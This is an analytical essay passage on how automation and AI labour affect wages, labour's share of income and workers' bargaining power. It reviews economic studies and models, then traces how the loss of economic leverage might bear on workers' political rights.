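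In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains 52 percent of the growth in wage gaps between groups of American workers since 1980, and that lost rents account for about a fifth of that. They also estimate that the waste in cases like the car plant offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains. These estimates depend on a model of how tasks and wages are related, but employers clearly have more incentive to replace workers who have bargained successfully.

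The threat of automation can affect pay before a firm buys any machines, as in the bargaining formula. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu built this threat into a model of the American economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). In the model, a firm that can't fill a job on good terms may automate it instead. Automation is more attractive in a boom, so the threat grows when a tight labour market would otherwise strengthen workers, and wages rise less as a result. Leduc and Liu find that this helps to explain why American unemployment swings so much more than wages do. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer the threat from how well the model fits the data and do not observe employers making it.

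### Why labour as a whole kept its place

About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and about 2 percent did in 2000. Machinery took over most of the farm work, yet most people still had jobs.

One reason is complementarity. Suppose a shirt takes 50 minutes of weaving and 10 minutes of sewing, and a power loom cuts the weaving to 1 minute. An hour of work now produces more than five shirts instead of one, and most of that hour goes to sewing. The industry needs more workers if cheaper shirts lead people to buy six times as many, but about 63 percent fewer if people buy only twice as many.

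The other reason is that people took up new tasks. David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also find that automation has eroded demand for labour faster in the past four decades than before.

The adjustment could take generations. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent.

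Horses show that machines can replace a source of labour almost entirely. American farms kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Engines took over pulling and carrying, and horses had few other skills that anyone would pay for. People have so far always been able to do useful work that machines could not, but AGI by definition could do both the old tasks and any new ones.

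Many forecasters still expect new work to appear. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. The forecast depends on employers continuing to prefer people over machines for the new work.

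### Was it policy or technology?

American workers lost bargaining power well before modern AI, and economists disagree about why. In *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers blame weaker unions, tougher shareholders and changes in policy. They calculate that the extra pay workers got from being in a union, a large firm or a well-paying industry fell from about 12 percent of the net output of non-financial companies in the early 1980s to about 6 percent in the 2010s. Their explanation also accounts for low inflation alongside low unemployment, since workers with less power push less hard for pay rises.

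Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute reach a similar conclusion from productivity data. By their figures, output per hour grew about 3.1 percent a year in the business cycle that began in 1960 and only 1.5 percent in the one that began in 2007. If machines were making workers unnecessary, it should have grown unusually fast while pay stagnated. Productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s as the internet spread, but ordinary workers' pay also grew well, which Bivens and Zipperer attribute to low unemployment.

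They also deny that technology causes mass joblessness. In the five recessions before the pandemic, annual growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in what the economy could produce fell by only 0.4. People lost their jobs because spending had collapsed, not because machines had suddenly made them redundant.

This is good evidence against a sudden wave of automation, but productivity is a poor measure of how much the threat of automation weakens workers. Idle robots weakened the potters' bargaining position. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces also adds little to output per hour, as in the car plant. The Economic Policy Institute accepts that employers who already have more bargaining power can use technology to claim more of a firm's output, so the two explanations are closer than they seem.

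Cross-country evidence suggests that policy explains a large part of American workers' lost rents. Other rich countries adopted the same computers and robots, but several kept much stronger unions. This matters for step 3 because it suggests that American workers could lose half their rents while employers still needed them. It also suggests that better laws could restore some of what they lost, as long as employers continue to need them.

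### A record low labour share

The American labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, as Roytburg reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). Output grew 1.7 percent while hours worked grew only 0.3 percent, and pay was flat or slightly down after inflation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told her that the productivity gains behind this largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cost control and investment. He does not think the share will necessarily stop falling at 50 percent.

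Estimates of how far labour's share of income has fallen depend on how economists measure it. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that this guess produced about a third of the fall in the main official series. Some business owners also take their pay as profit to save tax. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this explained about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 1978.

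Official statistics now treat spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured income from capital. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this change could account for the whole long-run decline in labour's share of income.

Equipment that wears out quickly causes a similar problem. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays workers $55 and spends $15 replacing worn-out equipment. Labour gets 55 percent of the total, or about 65 percent of what remains after replacement. If pay then falls to $52 and replacement rises to $20, labour's share of the total drops to 52 percent, but its share of what remains is still 65 percent. AI chips lose value quickly, so labour's share of the total could fall during a data-centre boom without owners keeping a larger part of the net income.

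Wages can rise even when there is a real fall in the labour share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the declining share contributed about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In their model, automation gives workers a smaller share of a much larger output. They note that this result assumes competitive markets, and that a fall caused by employers' market power would lower wages directly.

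A more basic weakness of their estimate is that its sign depends on the unit used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1 percent rise in the labour share changes the wage by 1 − λ ln(k) percent, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With λ at 0.6 and k at $250, the result is −2.3, so a lower labour share raises wages. Entering the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars gives +1.8, so a lower share reduces wages. The estimate is therefore weak support for the claim that further automation would raise pay.

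### Fewer first jobs

The clearest signs of AI's effect on jobs are among young office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from late 2022 onwards. They found that, after allowing for firm-wide changes, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. According to MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026), firms are hiring fewer young people rather than firing them.

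In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out all but very small average effects on earnings and hours. But their data end in 2024, when AI systems could do far less than they can now.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

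The Burning Glass Institute studies the labour market, and RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, backed by about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Their researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the start of job losses in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that office work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic.

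The evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI, though the effect is modest. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the wider economy.

Employers may also be changing what they want from beginners. *AI upends entry level job market* describes how the consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job adverts. Between 2019 and 2025, AI-exposed entry-level roles that required skills such as leadership and judgment grew 35 percent, while comparable roles that did not require them shrank 10 percent. Adverts are an imperfect guide, because an employer can ask for judgment and still give the new recruit routine work.

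### Investment that needs few workers

AI could reduce demand for labour even if it never did anyone's job. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that spending on data centres is pushing up interest rates and squeezing out investment in housing, offices and factories. Since the start of 2023, American investment in technology has risen as a share of the economy while other investment has fallen. Other investment did not fall in this way during the 1990s technology boom, which foreign money largely financed.

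Data centres employ very few people once they are running. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), Krugman cites an estimate that a large one costs about $8.2 billion. Typical estimates put its permanent staff at 50 to 150. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Technology companies may spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and Krugman calculates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects this to lead to lower wages and a weaker position for workers rather than ten million more unemployed people.

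The figure of ten million is probably too precise for such a rough calculation. If each American worker used $700,000 of assets, the total would exceed $100 trillion, which must include homes and roads as well as business equipment. A new house supports few permanent jobs, so if data centres mainly displace housing, far fewer jobs will be lost than if they displace factories. Krugman's charts also cannot show how much other investment would have fallen anyway.

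His argument still adds to step 4, because owners who put their money into data centres have more capital that needs almost nobody to run it. They therefore depend less on workers, whether or not the AI works well.

### Less power or less demand?

Lower pay could mean that employers want less labour or that workers have become less able to bargain for pay. The two causes should have different observable effects.

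| What to measure | If demand for labour fell | If workers lost bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and vacancies | Fall | Hold steady or rise |
| Pay of established staff compared with newcomers | Little change | Falls |
| Staff's share of a firm's windfall | Little change | Falls |
| Pay where AI could do the job but the firm does not use it | Little change | Falls |

The first row is the easiest to check but the least reliable. Workers who bargain less well are cheaper, so firms should want more of them. But if an employer gains power because its rivals have closed, it may cut both pay and jobs, as the quarry owner would. Pay is also slow to fall, so a drop in demand may at first show up only in hiring.

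So far, the evidence from office work looks more like a fall in demand for workers than a loss of worker power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had changed much more than their pay. Quartz described white-collar job openings and wage growth declining together. The longer fall in worker rents that Stansbury and Summers measured looks more like a loss of power, but most of it happened before AI could have caused it.

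Repeating two earlier studies would better test whether AI is weakening workers' position. If it is, American workers' share of the gains from a valuable patent should now be falling fastest in occupations whose work AI can do, even at firms that have not adopted it. A German worker's death should also now bring colleagues a smaller pay rise if the firm could use AI to cover the dead worker's tasks.

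Researchers could also compare pay over time in similar jobs where one union contract restricts AI and another allows it. They would have to account for union strength, because strong unions are more likely to win such restrictions and would probably have won better pay anyway. A court ruling or a change in the law that suddenly made the restrictions unenforceable would help, because it would change what employers could threaten without first changing how much work they needed.

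## What AI labour would change in theory

Labour as a whole remained in demand through two centuries of mechanisation because people moved to work that machines could not do. AI labour might leave no such work. Economists have several models of what would happen then, and the models' predictions differ less on labour's share of income than on wages.

### A worker that someone can own

An employer who wants another AI accountant can copy the software and pay for the compute. The copy can work through the night, and its owner keeps what it earns. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) call AI labour "labour-like in production" but "capital-like in accumulation". It does tasks that used to need a person, but owners can add more of it by investing, as they can with lorries or looms, and can use the income from it to do so.

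Owners have depended on workers for savings as well as for work, since pension contributions and bank deposits help pay for new machines. If automation cuts wages too fast, it can reduce the money available for further automation. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point where owners can finance further automation from their own income. Suppose further automation costs $30 billion a year, and the owners of capital and AI labour save a quarter of what they earn. If they earn $80 billion, they save $20 billion and need another $10 billion from workers' savings. Once they earn $120 billion, they can cover the full cost themselves.

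In Edhan and Hellman's model, further automation can strengthen owners' financial independence even if it lowers output, as long as it shifts enough income from workers to owners. They do not estimate when this would happen in an actual economy.

### How easily AI replaces people

The elasticity of substitution, σ, decides what happens to labour's share as capital piles up. If σ is constant, then

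capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker means a smaller share for capital. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the wells. If they all dig more wells, they sell far more water, but the price falls by even more and their combined income drops.

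Suppose capital gets 40 percent of income and labour 60 percent, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold with no other change.

| σ | Capital's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 87% | 21 times | 4.6 times |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 98.5% | 41 times | unchanged |

The wage does not fall in any row because, with only two inputs and constant returns to scale, more capital either raises each worker's productivity or leaves it unchanged. At σ = 2, workers get 13 percent of income but earn 4.6 times their old wage.

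Wages can fall if people and AI have to share a third input. In Yango (2026), *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, firms combine ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, with a blend of human and AI labour, and σ measures how easily AI replaces people within the blend. Extra AI labour pushes wages up by raising output per worker and pushes them down by taking over tasks. If ordinary capital stays fixed, wages rise as long as σ is below 1/α, where α is ordinary capital's share in production. Yango sets α at 0.33, so the threshold is about 3. Labour's share of income falls whenever σ is above 1, so if σ is between 1 and about 3, AI raises wages but lowers labour's share.

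With σ at 2, the value Yango uses, a 10 percent increase in AI labour would raise output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and reduce labour's share by about 1 percent of its initial value. With σ at 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the same increase would lower the wage by about 0.27 percent.

Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the high ones reach only about 1.3, so Yango considers values above 3 implausible. But those estimates are for ordinary machinery. Yango admits that direct estimates for AI are scarce, and the value for an AI system that can do a person's whole job could easily exceed 3. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review a wider range of models and find that full automation of production reliably lowers the labour share, while wages may rise or fall, depending partly on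 how much natural resources matter.

### Complements until now

Trammell and Patel think σ has been below 1 and will rise above it. Their main evidence about the past is a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently finds that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among countries with similarly advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares.

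Their other, less direct evidence is that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. Suppose an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work equally well. Making the robots 1 percent better would be like adding ten robots, while making the workers 1 percent better would be like adding one worker, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In fact inventors have concentrated on labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. Their focus on labour also helps to explain why capital's share stayed between 20 and 40 percent for so long, instead of collapsing as in the first row of the table. Better technology made each hour of work more productive, so the effective supply of labour kept up with capital.

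The most advanced economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries, which also suggests that capital cannot yet expand production without more labour. If it could, machines could in effect build more machines, and each improvement in technology would permanently speed up growth.

The economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. He pointed out that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-20th century than before or since, and that capital's share also dipped then, as it should if σ is above 1. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse if housing is excluded. Piketty himself put little weight on σ. In remarks quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he says that a value slightly above 1 would be enough to explain recent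 decades, but that he finds weaker unions and internationally mobile capital more plausible causes. If so, capital's share has risen recently largely because of changes in bargaining power.

Albrecht also puts most estimates of σ well below 1. But past estimates are not conclusive about AI, because they measure how easily firms replaced people with machines that could do only a small part of human work. Trammell and Patel base their case about the future on a separate argument. Suppose the economy keeps growing and workers always get at least a tenth of its income, so that wages rise without limit. If a machine that can fully replace a worker is available at any fixed price, wages will eventually exceed that price, and firms will buy the machine. So labour's share cannot stay above a tenth, or any other fixed level, forever. The argument fails if the machines need something so scarce that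 their cost rises as fast as wages.

### When labour and compute add up

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo works out where such an economy would end up. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, controlling machines when the work is physical, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, and its price rises without limit unless the economy gets ever more of it. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and its price still won't rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, though he says the boundary will depend on what people in the future want.

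The model then works as follows.

1. Compute keeps growing, but the number of people does not.
2. If only people did some bottleneck task, it would hold back the rest of the economy and its price would climb.
3. Once the price exceeds the cost of doing the task with compute, firms start using compute for it. In the end this happens to every bottleneck task.
4. From then on, a person doing bottleneck work adds only as much as the compute they save.

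If an hour of a surveyor's work would take 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $0.40 elsewhere, the surveyor's hour is worth $20. Firms leave supplementary work to people only when wages are lower than the cost of the compute needed to do it.

Leaving supplementary work aside, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, labour and compute might multiply each other, so that either was worthless alone. Now they simply add up. Output grows with Q, while H and A settle at fixed levels. Wages therefore stop rising, and labour's share of income tends to zero.

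Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. A small group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy they would do this if it paid better than their jobs, so total wages can't be lower than they were. This reasoning holds only if compute and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, the workers have to outbid AI companies for it.

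Individual workers can still lose. If compute is the constraint, wages adjust gradually. If software is the constraint, a profession may earn more and more because it does the one thing AI can't, then take a sudden pay cut when a new system can.

### How far off the limit is

Restrepo's formula caps labour's share at H/(Q + H), where Q is the computing power of the world's computers and H is that of all human brains combined. He cites estimates that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 in 2023. The computers' total was therefore at least a thousand times the capacity of one brain, but the formula compares it with the capacity of everyone's brains together.

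| | Low brain estimate | High brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for 8 billion brains | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 |
| As a multiple of world compute in 2023 | 80,000 | 8 million |
| Ceiling on labour's share at that level of compute | 99.999% | 99.99999% |
| Growth in compute needed for a ceiling of 1% | 8 million-fold | 800 million-fold |

If compute doubled every year from 2023, the ceiling on labour's share would fall to 1 percent in about 23 years on the low estimate and 30 on the high one. Restrepo cites a long-run limit on compute of 10^54 operations per second, at which labour's share would be too small to notice.

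But the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much compute a job needs. A pocket calculator, for example, does sums with far fewer operations than a bookkeeper's brain. If AI could do an average person's work with 10^14 operations per second, matching all human work would take only 800 times the 2023 level of compute. Better software would therefore bring that point closer. It would also lower wages relative to the price of compute, because doing a worker's job would take less compute.

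Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian accept much of this framework in their published reply, *Discussion* (2025), but doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–18. The chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, and they also note that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They still expect physical limits to slow hardware improvement. Even where AI can do a task, it may cost more than a person for a long time. They cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision in which employing people stayed worthwhile for decades, even with AI costs halving every year.

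They are also less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today would start from partial automation, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Workers also might not get the value of what they add if the owners of AI companies became powerful enough to change how the economy distributes income.

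If the economy approached the limit slowly, the next few years would matter more than the limit itself. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three paths to 2030. In the mildest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth.

### Comparative advantage

A common objection is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that low-skilled workers have competed for centuries with a growing number of people who are better than them at every task, yet their incomes have risen a lot. A brilliant engineer can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so the factory hires someone else for the line. AI systems would also face limits,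 so their owners would leave some tasks to people.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write 1 report or cook 4 meals. The AI is better at both. But it gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report, so the person should cook.

The person's earnings depend on how much AI there is. Once there is enough of it to do some of the cooking, 4 meals are worth two-fifths of an hour of AI time, so the person earns $20 if AI costs $50 an hour and 40 cents if it costs $1. Engineers never pushed down other people's wages this far, because nobody could make more engineers whenever their time became valuable. Restrepo gives the same answer, that when one trading partner keeps growing, it ends up producing both goods and setting their relative price.

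Forty cents may be enough to live on, because meals are now cheap too. The person still cooks 4 meals an hour and can still trade an hour's work for 4 meals. But if AI companies want the farmland for solar panels, ingredients could become so expensive that a meal costs far more than the cook's labour is worth. Something similar happened to horses, which could pull a plough as well as ever but needed land and feed that farmers could put to better use. Commenters on Tabarrok's essay made this comparison, and one objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat. In a follow-up, Tabarrok concedes that high wages are not certain, but he expects people to fare better than horses because they can use new technology and own the AI.

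For now, land is not the main constraint. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for around 5 percent of world income, though they expect that share to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories cover the planet. Until then, comparative advantage is a fair reason to expect some paid work to survive, but not to expect employers to need it.

### Bottlenecks that last

Workers could do very well if some essential tasks stayed hard to automate. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that spending shifts towards what an economy produces least efficiently. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, where machines do nearly everything, but a pound of corn chips costs around $4, because people still drive the lorries and stock the shelves. Computers have taken over much of the work people once did, yet American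 business investment in computers and software has peaked at around 4 percent of national income. On this view, AI would be worst for workers if it were only slightly better than them, because it would take their jobs without making goods and services much cheaper.

This is the case in the top row of the σ table, with AI as the plentiful capital. It is most likely to hold for physical work. The essay lists hospital jobs such as moving patients and putting in IV lines, and describes robots that could do them as a distant prospect. Some physical work may change sooner if robots such as Hyundai's Atlas work as planned. The essay also accepts that workers would get a vanishingly small share of income if no bottlenecks remained.

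High pay for bottleneck work is also a reason to automate it. A hospital that spends most of its budget on nurses has more to gain from a robotic nurse than from a better scheduling system. How long a bottleneck lasts depends on whether engineers can automate the work, and economics is of little use in predicting that.

Not everyone would gain while bottlenecks lasted. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) treats AI as a product of human labour and divides workers into three groups.

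| Workers | Examples | Wages as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Those who can build AI | Software architects, researchers | Grow faster than the economy |
| Those whom AI neither needs nor replaces | Nurses, managers | Grow with the economy |
| Those whom AI replaces | Routine coders, data analysts | Fall |

While AI is taking over workers' jobs, the pay gap between AI builders and those workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. If AI builders account for half the cost of making AI, doubling its productivity quadruples the ratio of their wage to that of the workers it replaces. Training more AI builders would not narrow the gap, because the AI industry would absorb them.

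The first group would have a lot of bargaining power, but only because Jackson and Kanik assume that AI can't do the group's work. That assumption already looks doubtful, given Amodei's account of engineers who leave nearly all their coding to AI.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers may insist on a human worker. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay to see. Chess programs have long been able to beat any human, but the best human players still earn a living from the game.

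Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts people would still insist on a human. Trammell and Patel make the weaker claim that machines don't have to take over every job, as long as customers see the machine-made version as a close enough substitute and don't move most of their spending to the human one.

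Labour's share would not go to zero if customers moved their spending to services from other people. If they always spent a tenth of their income on these services, labour's share could never drop below 10 percent, and the pay of actors and waiters would rise with the economy. In Restrepo's terms, this would be bottleneck work that compute could never do, which his assumptions rule out. He may be right about therapy, but the assumption is hard to defend for sport.

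Such work would give people an income but little power over owners. If every footballer and waiter went on strike, owners would go without football and table service, but their factories and data centres would keep running. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that growth could continue indefinitely as long as AI did enough of the other work.

### Does profit need living labour?

Some Marxists think full automation would destroy profit itself. In Marx's theory only human labour creates new value, and profit comes from surplus value, the part of that value which workers don't get back in wages. Machines merely pass on the value of the labour that went into making them. In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026), this becomes a model of AGI:

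profit rate = e × w × (1 − a) × L ÷ total capital

Here L is the number of tasks, a is the share of them that AI has taken over, w is the wage per task and e is surplus value per dollar of wages. As a approaches 1, surplus value and the profit rate both go to zero. In Song's numerical example, the profit rate falls from 86 percent to under 5 percent by the time AI does 99 percent of the tasks.

If this were right, capital would always depend on labour, because owners who replaced all their workers would have no profits. But this conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that AI creates no value, which Song does not test.

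The economist Ian Steedman answered an earlier version of the claim in *Robots and Capitalism* (1985), a reply to an article by Tessa Morris-Suzuki. She had argued that factories could do without workers only as long as people still wrote the software. Steedman modelled an economy with three industries.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 5 software |
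| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumer goods | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumer good |

The three industries use up all 5 units of software and all 8 units of hardware, which leaves one consumer good as the net product. If software needs one unit of labour and workers get half the net product, the profit rate is about 13 percent at prices that give every industry the same rate of return. If software needs no labour, surplus value is zero, but the profit rate rises to about 32 percent. Owners then get the whole consumer good because there are no workers to pay.

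A second reply is that profit is mathematically linked to surplus labour, but this doesn't make labour special. *The Struggle with Inequality* (2021) points out that one can calculate how much wheat or petrol goes into every product, just as Marx did with labour. By that measure, an economy that makes a profit "exploits" wheat and petrol too. All these results hold because the economy produces more than it uses up.

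Together these replies refute the claim that profit is impossible without workers. A Marxist could still say that an economy without wage labour would no longer be capitalism, but that is a question of definition and gives workers no bargaining power. In Steedman's example, owners don't need workers as customers either, since they can consume the net product themselves.

### A wage without a hold on production

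Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed". Workers in that world still earn a wage, however. The next table compares three economies with the same number of workers and shows what owners would get if all the workers stopped working.

| Economy | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Owners' income during a total walkout |
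|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| σ = 2, with 100 times as much capital | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 1,600 |
| Restrepo's limit | 960 | 60 | 900 | 900 |

In the first economy, nothing gets made without workers, so a walkout costs the owners all their income. In the second, a walkout costs the owners only 13 percent of their income, even though workers earn 4.6 times as much as in the first.

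In the third, workers earn exactly what they earn in the first. A walkout reduces output by 60 but saves the owners 60 in wages, so they are no worse off. In the bargaining formula, v has risen until there is no surplus left to split. The figures assume that owners can move compute to the strikers' tasks at once. If they couldn't, a sudden strike would cost them something. Some supplementary workers might also cause disruption out of proportion to their pay, for instance if all the judges went on strike together. But this would last only until the courts had enough compute to replace them.

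Workers in the third economy, like the potters whose employer had robots standing by, could earn as much as ever and still be unable to hold up production by refusing to work.

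## From economic leverage to political rights

Workers who have the vote can still use it when they can no longer halt production. According to step 3 of the argument, people won political rights partly because owners and rulers needed something from them. Theories of how this happened disagree about whether the powerful needed social peace, taxes, soldiers or skilled staff. AI labour would not affect all four needs in the same way.

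### The vote as a promise

In the 19th century most Western elites extended the vote to people who then used it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites who feared unrest often could not have prevented revolution by paying off the poor while keeping power, because the poor could not rely on the payments to continue.

Suppose a poor family lives on 50 a year under elite rule. Redistribution would raise that to 70. A revolution would raise it only to 60, because fighting destroys part of what the rebels seize. Revolt is possible only in some years, for example when a war has weakened the army. The elite will pay for redistribution in those years, but it has no reason to continue once the danger passes. Over 20 years, starting in a year when revolt is possible, the family can expect these totals:

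| The family gets | If revolt is possible one year in five | If revolt is possible four years in five |
|---|---|---|
| Money in dangerous years only | 1,096 | 1,324 |
| A revolution | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The vote | 1,400 | 1,400 |

If revolt is rarely possible, the poor do better by rebelling when they can than by accepting payments. The elite therefore has to offer a lasting benefit, and the vote provides one because it lets the poor set taxes even when they can't revolt. If revolt is nearly always possible, payments are enough and the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had an unusually strong socialist movement, got welfare programmes long before it got a government answerable to parliament.

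The family in this example does not have to work for anyone. Work matters mainly because it affects how much each side would lose in a revolt. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor are most threatening when they have little to lose by revolting, as in a recession. People without jobs have no wages to lose, so mass unemployment could make revolt more likely. But it could also make revolt less harmful to the elite. Carvalho points out that riots and strikes used to threaten industrial production as well as the elite's safety, whereas a factory without workers would stop only if rioters got inside.

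The same theory explains why elites might try to take the vote back. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to support a coup, and they have more to gain from one in a very unequal society. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* applies this reasoning to automation and predicts that elites would turn against democracy because they would have too much to lose from it.

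In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the threat-of-revolution theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries rather than unrest at home, because people may protest when they already expect reform. They found strong support for the theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes a common objection, that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Both findings are consistent with elites giving way only when they thought a revolt might succeed, but neither shows that elites gave way because they needed workers.

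### Taxes and soldiers

A ruler who depends on taxes needs people to earn money and hand some of it over. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that demands for representation grew out of the crown's attempts to raise taxes. In 1985 Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien added that rulers have most reason to consult people whose wealth is easy to move or hide. A king can tax a farmer by counting the sheaves in his field, but a merchant can ship his silver abroad, so the king asks the merchant what he wants in return for paying.

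Taxation does not always create pressure for democracy. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross (2001) quotes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little such pressure. Where taxation does bring political influence, that influence goes to those who pay. Carvalho expects that once the AI industry pays much of the tax, it will gain a say in what the government finances.

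Armies provide a third link, because weapons that suit large armies make ordinary people more valuable to the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) illustrates this with ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, but iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

Modern wars have often brought wider voting rights. Britain's 1918 reform, passed while millions were in uniform, extended the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30, expanding the electorate from under 8 million to more than 21 million. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war triggered suffrage reform. But the Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history without giving its soldiers a meaningful vote, so a state's need for soldiers is not enough to secure voting rights.

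Much of the rich world no longer relies on mass armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made huge armies practical, while precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took away anyone's vote as a result, though both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

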